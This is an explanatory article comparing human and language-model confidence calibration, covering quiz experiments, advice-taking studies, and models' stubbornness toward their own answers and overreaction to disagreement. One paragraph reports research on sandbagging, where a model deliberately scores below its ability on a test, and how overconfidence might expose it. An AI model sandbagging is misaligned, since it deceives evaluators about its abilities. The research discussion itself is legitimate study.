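Moore and Healy measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, such as geography and films. The students didn't know how hard the next quiz would be.

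Before each quiz, students gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did so again after answering the questions but before seeing the correct answers. Then they marked their own answers, estimated the other person's score a third time and learned what it was.

For each quiz, a student could earn up to $25 by ranking above other participants and up to $2 for each set of probabilities. The experimenters paid out the average of five rounds drawn at random. If a student gave probability $p$ to the score that turned out to be right, and $p_k$ to each possible score $k$, the reward in dollars for her probabilities was

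$$1+2p-\sum_{k=0}^{10}p_k^2$$

A student who put all the probability on one score earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Splitting the probability equally between two scores, one of them right, earned $1.50. As with the Brier score, honest probabilities earn the most on average under this rule. A student could have made her score predictable by deliberately answering everything wrong, but she would have lost far more in prize money than she gained, and hardly anyone seems to have tried it.

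After the students had answered the questions, their average results were:

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. If the other participants scored the same as them on average, the students must have estimated the others' average at about 2.9 points when it was 0.7. On easy quizzes, students underestimated their own scores and thought they had done better than other people. Across the 18 quizzes, those that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement, with a correlation of −0.64.

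Before the quizzes, the students expected the same average score, 5.36, for themselves and for the other person. The actual average over the three levels was 5.16, so their general expectations were about right.

These results help explain why earlier research seemed inconsistent. Studies that found strong overestimation tended to use hard trivia questions, while the best-known findings of overplacement came from easier activities such as driving. Moore and Healy cite evidence that experienced drivers consider themselves better than average but beginners consider themselves worse. In another study they cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average.

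Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The 90% ranges calculated from the students' probabilities contained the actual score 73% of the time. That figure rose from 55% before they saw the questions to 86% after they answered them.

### Why estimates of others are pulled further

Moore and Healy explain the pattern by how much information people have. After a quiz, a student has an imperfect sense of how she did and knows even less about how others did. The less information a sensible person has, the more she relies on what she expected beforehand.

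In their model, a student's score is $X_i=S+L_i$, where $S$ is the average score on the quiz and $L_i$ is her own skill or luck relative to others. Beforehand, she expects $S$ to be $m$, with variance $v_S$, and $L_i$ to be zero, with variance $v_L$. Answering the questions gives her an impression of her score, $y_i$, which is right on average but contains random error with variance $v_E$. Her best estimates of her own score and of another person's score are then

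$$E[X_i\mid y_i]=w_1m+(1-w_1)y_i,\qquad w_1=\frac{v_E}{v_S+v_L+v_E}$$

$$E[X_j\mid y_i]=w_2m+(1-w_2)y_i,\qquad w_2=\frac{v_L+v_E}{v_S+v_L+v_E}$$

Her estimate of the other person's score puts more weight on the prior expectation $m$ than her estimate of her own score does, because her own skill or luck affected her impression but doesn't affect his score. The article prints $w_2$ in the formula for her own score, apparently by mistake. With that weight, her two estimates would be identical and she would never misplace herself.

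Suppose she expects a score of 5 and the variances are $v_S=6$, $v_L=3$ and $v_E=1$. The weights on her prior are then 0.1 for herself and 0.4 for others. The quiz is hard, she and another student both score 1, and her impression of her own score happens to be exactly right. She can't be sure of that, so her estimates are

$$0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.4\times5+0.6\times1=2.6$$

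The quiz taker overestimates her own score by 0.4 points and believes she is 1.2 points behind someone who did equally well. If the quiz is easy and both score 9, she estimates 8.6 for herself and 7.4 for the other person, so she underestimates her own score by 0.4 points and overplaces herself by 1.2 points.

She hasn't reasoned badly in either case. Her estimates look biased only to an experimenter who knows the scores. Practice would therefore do little to remove the errors, and the students' estimates did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds, even though they learned their scores every time. Moore and Healy claim only that people's estimates usually fall between what they expected and what they observed, not that people calculate like this.

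The students' estimates broadly support the model. In a statistical analysis, their prior expectation had a weight of 0.08 in estimates of their own score and 0.28 in estimates of the other person's score. Their estimates of the other person's score also depended on how easy the quiz actually was, so students must have considered how hard others would find the questions, which the simple model leaves out.

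As with the hard-easy effect, the limits of the scale may partly explain the result on hard quizzes. A student who scored 0 can't underestimate her own score, and greater uncertainty about another person's score would raise her estimate of it further. Moore and Healy cite other work on estimates without such limits, but their own quizzes can't separate the two explanations.

### Three models and ten questions at a time

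In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in the first half of 2024. They couldn't obtain the original questions, so they used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. Each quiz had ten questions, as in the human experiment.

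The researchers asked the model for its confidence in several ways. In one, the model gave an answer and a confidence level for a single question. In another, it answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right, much as the students did. In the researchers' own method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, but answered them only in response to a separate prompt.

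After answering, models often greatly overestimated their scores. Claude 3 Sonnet got 24% of the expert physics questions right, about the same as random guessing. Its expected calibration error was 65 points, which implies that it typically expected to get about nine in ten right.

Asking without the answers reduced the average calibration error for all three models:

| Model | Confidence in single answers | Estimated score after answering | Estimated score without answering |
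|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |

These averages come from the nine results for each model, because the paper's summary column appears to swap the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper reports a 58% reduction for GPT-4o compared with confidence in single answers, but that was Claude 3 Sonnet's reduction, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

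A model can lower its calibration error without being able to tell hard quizzes from easy ones. Llama 3 70B averaged 59% correct across the nine sets. If it had estimated six out of ten every time, its average error would have been about 15 points, almost the same as the 14.5 it achieved. Nobody could have chosen that constant without knowing the results, but the comparison shows how much a model can gain just by lowering its confidence. Lower confidence also made the estimates less accurate on easy questions. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% right, its error rose from 1.4 points with single answers to 17.1 with answer-free estimates.

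Xu and colleagues found that estimates from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet stayed fairly flat as accuracy changed. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty when it didn't have to answer. Even then, it was less sensitive than the students, whose estimates rose by nearly 9 points for every 10-point rise in their scores.

GPT-4o's improvement was larger on two sets of 100 questions without answer options. It got 74% right on one set and 36% on the other, but its estimates after answering averaged 78% on both. Without answering, it estimated 75% and 25%. The second estimate is 11 points too low, but the paper reports a calibration error of only 6. That can't be right, because calibration error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

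The students gave their first estimates before seeing the questions and their second after answering them, so the experiment can't show whether people would also do better if they read the questions without answering. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer may lead a model to fall back on a standard level of confidence, but they didn't test this. The method is harder to apply to reasoning models, which may work out the answers before giving an estimate.

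### Can a persona stand in for other people?

To measure overplacement, Xu and colleagues told the models to act as "a randomly chosen person", an expert in the subject or a layman. In each role, a model answered the questions and separately estimated its score. The researchers compared its overestimation in that role with its overestimation as itself.

The role changed the models' confidence but hardly affected their accuracy. All three gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B also gave lower estimates as a randomly chosen person, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates in that role were closer to its accuracy. The researchers' overplacement score has the opposite sign from Moore and Healy's, so "overplacement" towards experts here means that the models placed themselves too low compared with experts.

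A persona is a poor substitute for another person because the model still has all its own knowledge. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten biology questions right both as itself and when acting as a layman, but estimates five in the layman's role. If real laymen would get five, the estimate is correct for them, but the test records an error of four points. The students, in contrast, estimated the score of someone who had taken the quiz, so Moore and Healy could check the estimate against that person's result.

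Telling a model to play a role may also lead it to talk the way such a person would. The estimates of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet also varied with the race, gender and age of the person they were playing, with little change in accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret those differences as stereotypes, and the same interpretation fits the differences between the expert and the layman. A better test would take ten questions that a group of students had already answered and ask a model how many a student would get right. Without such a test, it is unclear whether models misjudge how well they do relative to people.

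### Looking back on a game of Pictionary

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and chatbots use the experience of answering questions to judge how well they are doing. In the third study, 164 people practised identifying five quick sketches of things such as an owl and learned the correct answers. They then estimated how many of the next 20 sketches they would identify. After trying those 20 without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

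ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played the game 30 times in May and June 2024, so both chatbots are now more than two years old. The results were:

| | Correct out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |

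The last two columns show the size of each error but not its direction. People's errors shrank after the game, while both chatbots' errors grew. On average, Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to over 14.

People's estimates of their own scores improved modestly after the task. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon article by Bittel, Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15 and afterwards estimate 16, which would remove two thirds of the overestimate. In the Pictionary study, the average overestimate fell by about one third, from 0.7 to 0.5 sketches.

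Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on experiences that chatbots lack, such as how easily an answer came to mind. But ChatGPT-4 did have some information about its performance. Its confidence in single guesses distinguished right guesses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people. It also tended to be most confident on the same words as people. Perhaps it estimated a total of 16 because it had made each guess with about 80% confidence. If so, the error came from its level of confidence, not from a failure to look back.

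In two earlier studies, people and chatbots predicted outcomes and estimated how many of their predictions would come true, and the chatbots did as well as people or better. For American football games in late 2023, people were slightly underconfident, ChatGPT-3.5 was well calibrated and Google's Bard was somewhat overconfident. For nine categories of the 2024 Academy Awards, Gemini 1.0 Ultra averaged 6.13 correct predictions, the same as its average estimate. This match is weak evidence of good calibration, because all 15 of its attempts covered the same nine awards, and a few surprise winners would have made it look overconfident.

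Two later studies used factual questions and added Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. According to Bittel, Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other chatbots, but across the research only people adjusted their estimates after the task.

### Accepting or declining paid work

Estimates before a task matter most when someone has to decide whether to attempt it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such estimates on programming tasks. The models they tested ranged from Llama models and GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

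In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt. The researchers told it not to solve the task yet and warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. They then had the model attempt every task separately. They turned off extended reasoning because a model that could reason at length might solve the task before giving its estimate.

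All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so models that were better at programming were not reliably better at predicting their own success.

The second experiment offered models nine contracts in a row. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and got nothing if it declined. The full history stayed in the prompt, including the model's code, the outcomes of accepted contracts and its total profit. The instructions were to treat failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

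Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A sequence of nine can mix these two kinds in $2^9=512$ ways, and each model worked through all 512. Half of the contracts were within its ability, so on average accepting everything would earn nothing and perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. The choice of tasks probably made good decisions easier than in ordinary work, because it left out the 676 tasks that only some models solved.

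Experience helped some models much more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

Most of the gain came from declining more often, not from getting better at telling which contracts the model could complete. Suppose a model accepts 98% of the contracts it could complete and 85% of those it couldn't. Its average profit is $0.5\times0.98-0.5\times0.85$, or 6.5 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents per contract, even if it is no better at telling the two kinds apart. A model that couldn't tell them apart at all would average zero profit at any acceptance rate.

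Every model's average estimate was still above 50% after eight contracts, even though four of those contracts had been beyond its ability. That alone isn't unreasonable. If a model's earlier expectation of 80% deserved as much weight as ten trials, four successes in eight more trials should lower it only to 12 out of 18, or 67%. Models also learned nothing from contracts they declined. GPT-4.1's estimates barely moved, which is harder to justify. Showing a model its failures in a prompt doesn't change the model itself, as training it on outcomes would.

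Each model tended to accept contracts when its stated confidence was above some level and decline them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on estimates that were too high. Someone who cared only about average profit would set the level at 50%, but the models required more confidence than that, so the researchers describe them as risk-averse.

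A model that accepts only contracts it rates at, say, 80% or higher may dislike risk, or it may act as though 80% meant something closer to 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated confidence fell only slightly while it declined many more contracts, which fits either explanation. The calculation of risk aversion assumes that the model acts on its stated confidence, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

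Overconfidence would also interfere with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 50% of the tasks but expects to solve 80%, and aims for a score of 40%. It might deliberately fail half of the tasks it thinks it can solve, and so score about 25%. Barkan and colleagues argue that missing the target by this much could help evaluators notice the sandbagging.

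### Confidence during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested models on longer tasks. They used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real software by reading files, running commands and editing code. A model could take up to 70 steps. After each step it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting its work it gave a final estimate. The researchers stressed in the instructions that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the model solved the problem.

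The researchers expected the estimates to improve as models became familiar with a problem, but for most models they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially.

Discrimination, or how well the estimates separated successes from failures, improved at first for the Sonnet models because they quickly gained confidence on problems they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence on the other problems gradually rose too. Several recovered some of it when asked to reflect on their finished work. Most of the OpenAI models improved gradually, but only four of the ten models and settings discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first step.

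Models with extended reasoning did no better here than models without it. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o1 as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the finding doesn't depend only on early systems. Similarly, in Pictionary, attempting the task made chatbots more confident but no more accurate about their scores. However, no people attempted the programming tasks, and a person who has spent hours on a repair might also become too sure that it works.

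### Predicted and actual success at the terminal

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to configure a system, process data or repair code. It compared GLM-5.2, a large model with public weights, with two small models that can run on a personal computer. One of the small models, Tmax-9B, is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The 100 tasks in TBLite are easier than the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

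Each model read a task and estimated its chance of success before doing anything. The researchers averaged five such estimates and compared them with the results of 32 attempts, so one lucky or unlucky attempt had little effect. The predicted rates below are the actual success rates plus the reported overconfidence:

| Model | Tasks | Actual success | Predicted success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
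| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

The models' predictions fell by roughly 8 or 9 points for every 10-point fall in actual success between the easier and the harder set, which is close to the students' response to difficulty in the quiz experiment. But the models' predictions were far too high on both sets, while the students' estimates were about right on average.

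Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain these results. In their model, overestimation equals the weight on the prior multiplied by the distance between the prior and the actual score. For Qwen3.5-9B, the weight would be only about 0.15, because its predictions followed the change in difficulty so closely. Overestimating its TBLite score by 38 points would then require a prior expectation of around 300%. A pull towards a high prior could explain flat estimates like those of Claude 3 Sonnet, but here the models' impressions of their own ability must themselves be too favourable. Two sets of tasks give only a rough estimate of the weight, but even with generous allowances for rounding, the required prior is above 100% for all three models.

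The estimates were less useful within a set. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. If GLM-5.2 had predicted 86% for every task, its score would have been $0.13^2+0.73\times0.27$, or about 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B. Varying their predictions from task to task therefore barely improved the models' scores.

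The small models also had trouble recognising success afterwards. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts, but rated 31 of them as successful when it reviewed the records. Across all TBLite tasks, picking the attempt it rated highest out of 32 raised its success rate from 42% to 54%. GLM-5.2, judging the same attempts, reached 65%, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%.

The comparison includes only one large model, GLM-5.2, which solves 62% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The best systems solve 87%, and their estimates may be better. The problem is already practical for small models, because a phone or laptop could use a small model's estimate to decide when to hand a task to a larger one. On a task about authentication for a web service, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

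## Confidence in one's own answer against someone else's

After answering a question, people often hear a different answer from a colleague, a doctor or a chat assistant, and have to decide whether to change their own. Psychologists study this decision by showing participants someone else's answer and letting them revise theirs.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed each student her own answer beside another student's, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and asked for a final answer. Students earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. If $i$ is the initial answer, $a$ the advice and $f$ the final answer, then

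$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|f-i|}{|a-i|}$$

A weight of 0 means that the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Suppose her first answer for the canal is 1905, the advice is 1830 and her final answer is 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so her weight is 0.27, which was the average in the study. If she had moved halfway, she would have been within two years of the right answer, 1869.

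The review *Context of advice* points out that moving halfway toward the advice is the best policy only if both people are equally accurate. Yaniv's advisers were students much like the participants, so on average their answers should have been about as good. Students who knew more sensibly gave the advice less weight. But 28 of the 30 students gave the advice an average weight below one half, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them knew more than the typical adviser.

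How much accuracy people lose by discounting advice depends on how they discount it. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of $w$ multiplies the expected squared error of one person alone by $(1-w)^2+w^2$. This factor is 0.61 for a constant weight of 0.27 and 0.50 for equal weights, so someone who always moved 27% of the way toward the advice would get almost four fifths of the possible reduction in error. Someone who ignored the advice 73% of the time and adopted it completely the other 27% would have the same average weight but no reduction in expected error.

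Other studies have found similar weights. In *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), people trained to different levels on a judgement task moved 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. They took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, but even experienced participants took some from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, perhaps to share the responsibility for a mistake. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

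*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their answer 32% of the way towards the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Equal weight would be 50%, so people gave even apparently good advisers slightly less weight than themselves.

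### Why people favour their own answers

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answers but not for the adviser's. Someone who remembers reading about the Suez Canal has that memory as evidence for her date, but has no such evidence for the adviser's. This would also explain why people who know more take less advice, since they can recall more evidence for their own answers.

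Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this explanation by secretly swapping the answers. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw a reminder of each estimate alongside another participant's answer. On one question, the reminder was false, and the answer attributed to someone else was the participant's own first estimate. The analysis left out the 23% who said afterwards that they had noticed a change.

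In all four experiments, people favoured the number they believed was their own. If people favour their own answers because they remember the reasons for them, the other participants should have preferred the supposed advice, which was really their own answer. One experiment also put participants under time pressure, which should have made it harder to invent reasons for the number falsely presented as theirs, but they favoured it just as much.

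People probably have few specific reasons for their guess at a country's life expectancy, so reasons may matter more in judgments such as a doctor's diagnosis. Still, the swap shows that people can favour an answer just because they believe it is their own. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are wary of what others tell them because others may have different interests.

Not knowing how good the adviser is doesn't fully explain why people discount advice either. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven computer programs. Some programs were more accurate than the participant, some were less accurate, and one matched the participant's accuracy and confidence. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants how well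 they and the program performed. People adjusted to the differences between advisers, but they still gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, which hurt their performance most when the advice was best.

### The same answer as the model's or the user's

Researchers can run a similar swap on a language model without relying on false memories. A chat model receives the conversation as text that labels which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote, so researchers can put any answer under either label.

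Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four-option questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options in turn, either as the model's previous reply or within the user's message, and measured the model's confidence that it was correct. They used P(True), a stated percentage and a seven-point verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and expected calibration error were when the answer appeared as the model's own:

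| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra calibration error, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 26.1 points | 22.2 points |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Llama 3.1 70B raised its stated percentage by only 1.5 percentage points for its own answers, while the larger Qwen3 model raised it by 35.4 points.

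Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was about 198% to 315%, depending on the measure. When they appeared in the user's message, it was about 135% to 243%. A total of 315% means the models were on average 79% confident in each option, although only 25% were right.

Part of this extra confidence could be reasonable in ordinary use. If a model usually gets 75% of such questions right, an answer it has chosen deserves more confidence than an option picked at random. The experiment, however, attributed all four options to the model, including the three wrong ones, so the attribution was no evidence that an answer was right. With so many wrong answers, almost anything that lowers confidence will also improve calibration. But the effect also appeared on maths problems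 and on MMLU questions without options, where calibration error was still 6 to 18 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident the model is. A user can do this by pasting the answer into a new chat. This should reduce overconfidence, but it may do less to identify wrong answers. In the experiment, confidence didn't clearly separate right options from wrong ones, although some wrong options received up to 60% confidence as the model's own answer and almost none in the user's message.

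The researchers contrast their finding with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. They argue that if sycophancy were the stronger influence, models would have been more confident in the user's answers. But the user in this test didn't claim to believe anything. In the percentage version, one prompt presented a question "with answer" and asked about "the answer", while the other asked about "your answer". The test therefore compares the model's own answer with one attributed to nobody, so it doesn't show what happens when a user says the model is wrong.

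### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to disagreement. They asked a model which of two numbers was a city's latitude. They then told it that a second language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed with its answer, or they withheld the second model's answer. The second model was fictional, which let the researchers control its answers. They also either left the first model's answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

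Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on 2,000 questions. The researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy, rather than from a stated percentage. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. When the first answer was shown and the advice didn't disagree with it, the model never changed its answer.

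The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence it should have had. Suppose its initial confidence is $p$ and an adviser who is right with probability $q$ picks the other option. If their errors are independent, the correct new confidence is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

An initial confidence of 90% should therefore fall to 79% if an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's average departures from the correct confidence, in percentage points, were:

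| Model's first answer | No advice | Advice agrees | Advice disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 | +5 | −30 |
| Visible | +21 | +9 | +9 |

With its answer hidden, the model lost far too much confidence when the adviser disagreed. Its confidence changed by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, compared with 1.1 times when the adviser agreed. Cases in which the correct change is tiny can inflate such ratios, but the model's decisions also suggest that it overreacted to disagreement. With two options, it should change its answer only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. But when the adviser's accuracy was 60%, the model usually changed its answer if its confidence was below 92%, and when the adviser's accuracy was 70%, the threshold was 96%. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, the model usually changed its answer if its confidence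 was below 77%. Perhaps the model treated any mention of a different answer as a hint that its own was wrong, as it often is in conversation.

Stubbornness and yielding can coexist because they are separate errors that push confidence in opposite directions. Suppose a model is correctly 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%. But suppose that seeing its own answer multiplies the odds by 5, and that it reacts as though the adviser were 90% accurate, which divides the odds by 9. These invented numbers give the following results:

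| Situation | Odds for the first answer | Model's confidence | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, no advice | 20 to 1 | 95% | 80% |
| Answer hidden, adviser disagrees | 4 to 9 | 31% | 63% |
| Answer visible, adviser disagrees | 20 to 9 | 69% | 63% |

In the last row, the two errors happen to nearly cancel, so the model keeps its answer with about the right confidence. If the adviser simply repeated the objection and the model counted it as new evidence, the odds would fall to 20 to 81, and the model would give in, with only 20% confidence in its original answer. An assistant could therefore seem stubborn and then, moments later in the same conversation, too compliant.

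The model's tendency to keep a visible first answer depended on whether the answer was presented as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the answer came from a different language model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). On a test of which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's answers with wrong ones, and it corrected 74.5% of them, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

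GPT-4o also stuck to its own answer when it could see it, and overreacted to disagreement. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck to its visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because its token probabilities weren't available.

The models' attachment to their own answers looks much like the human bias, since Trouche's participants also favoured whatever was labelled as their own. But the models gave opposing advice too much weight, while people usually give another person's answer too little, even when they know how accurate the adviser is. The models also gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight, so they didn't show the confirmation bias that people often do. The tasks differed, because most of the human experiments used numerical estimates that people could adjust gradually, while the models had to choose between two options. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that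 training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential.

### When a user and a model disagree

When a user disagrees with an assistant, she has to decide whether to override it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, so that exactly one of them is right when they disagree. The model states 90% confidence, but on questions of this kind it is right only 60% of the time, as can easily happen with hard questions. The user is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong when she is. The formula for an adviser who disagrees then gives the chance that the model is right, with the model's accuracy as $p$ and the user's as $q$. Over 100 such questions, the expected results are:

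| | If the stated 90% were accurate | With the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 30 | 45 |
| Model right, user wrong | 22.5 | 15 |
| User right, model wrong | 7.5 | 30 |
| Chance that the model is right when they disagree | 75% | 33% |

If the user trusts the stated figure, she will give up her answer every time she and the model disagree, and her accuracy will fall from 75% to 60%. Her own overconfidence could cause the opposite mistake. If the model really were right 90% of the time and she believed she was right 95% of the time, she would keep her answers and miss an improvement from 75% to 90%.

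She can check the model without knowing any of the correct answers by counting how often they disagree. If she is right 75% of the time and the model 90%, they should disagree on about 30 questions in 100. If they disagree on 45, and she has judged her own accuracy correctly, the model is right only 60% of the time. The calculation assumes that her errors and the model's are independent.

People and models may instead make the same mistakes, because they have read the same misleading sources or the question itself is misleading. If the model also misses 80% of the questions that the user gets wrong, both are wrong on 20 questions in 100. The model alone is right on 5 and the user alone on 20, so the model's chance of being right when they disagree falls from 33% to 20%. Shared errors make it even more important to know who is more accurate, since the less accurate one has fewer chances to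 correct the other. If the model's stated 90% were accurate and the user also missed 80% of the questions the model gets wrong, the model would be right in 89% of their disagreements instead of 75%.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. An answer that both the user and the model give has an 82% chance of being right if their errors are independent, but only 73% with the shared errors, which is slightly less than the user's accuracy over all the questions. A user who reads the model's answer before forming her own is more likely to share its errors, so she will learn more from comparing answers if she writes hers down first.

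### What users infer from a model's wording

Most assistants don't give a percentage with each answer, so users have to judge its reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can do this. Their 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they took from token probabilities.

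Participants who read the models' usual explanations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The participants' AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right. Participants who expected the models to perform as well as usual would therefore have overestimated them. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

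In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin their answers by saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to a long explanation, which for GPT-3.5 was typically 115 words. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with doubt and more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them detect errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance.

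Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the token probability was low. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a reanalysis of existing responses, it doesn't show how people would react to an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence. They might learn to rely on its expressions of doubt even more.

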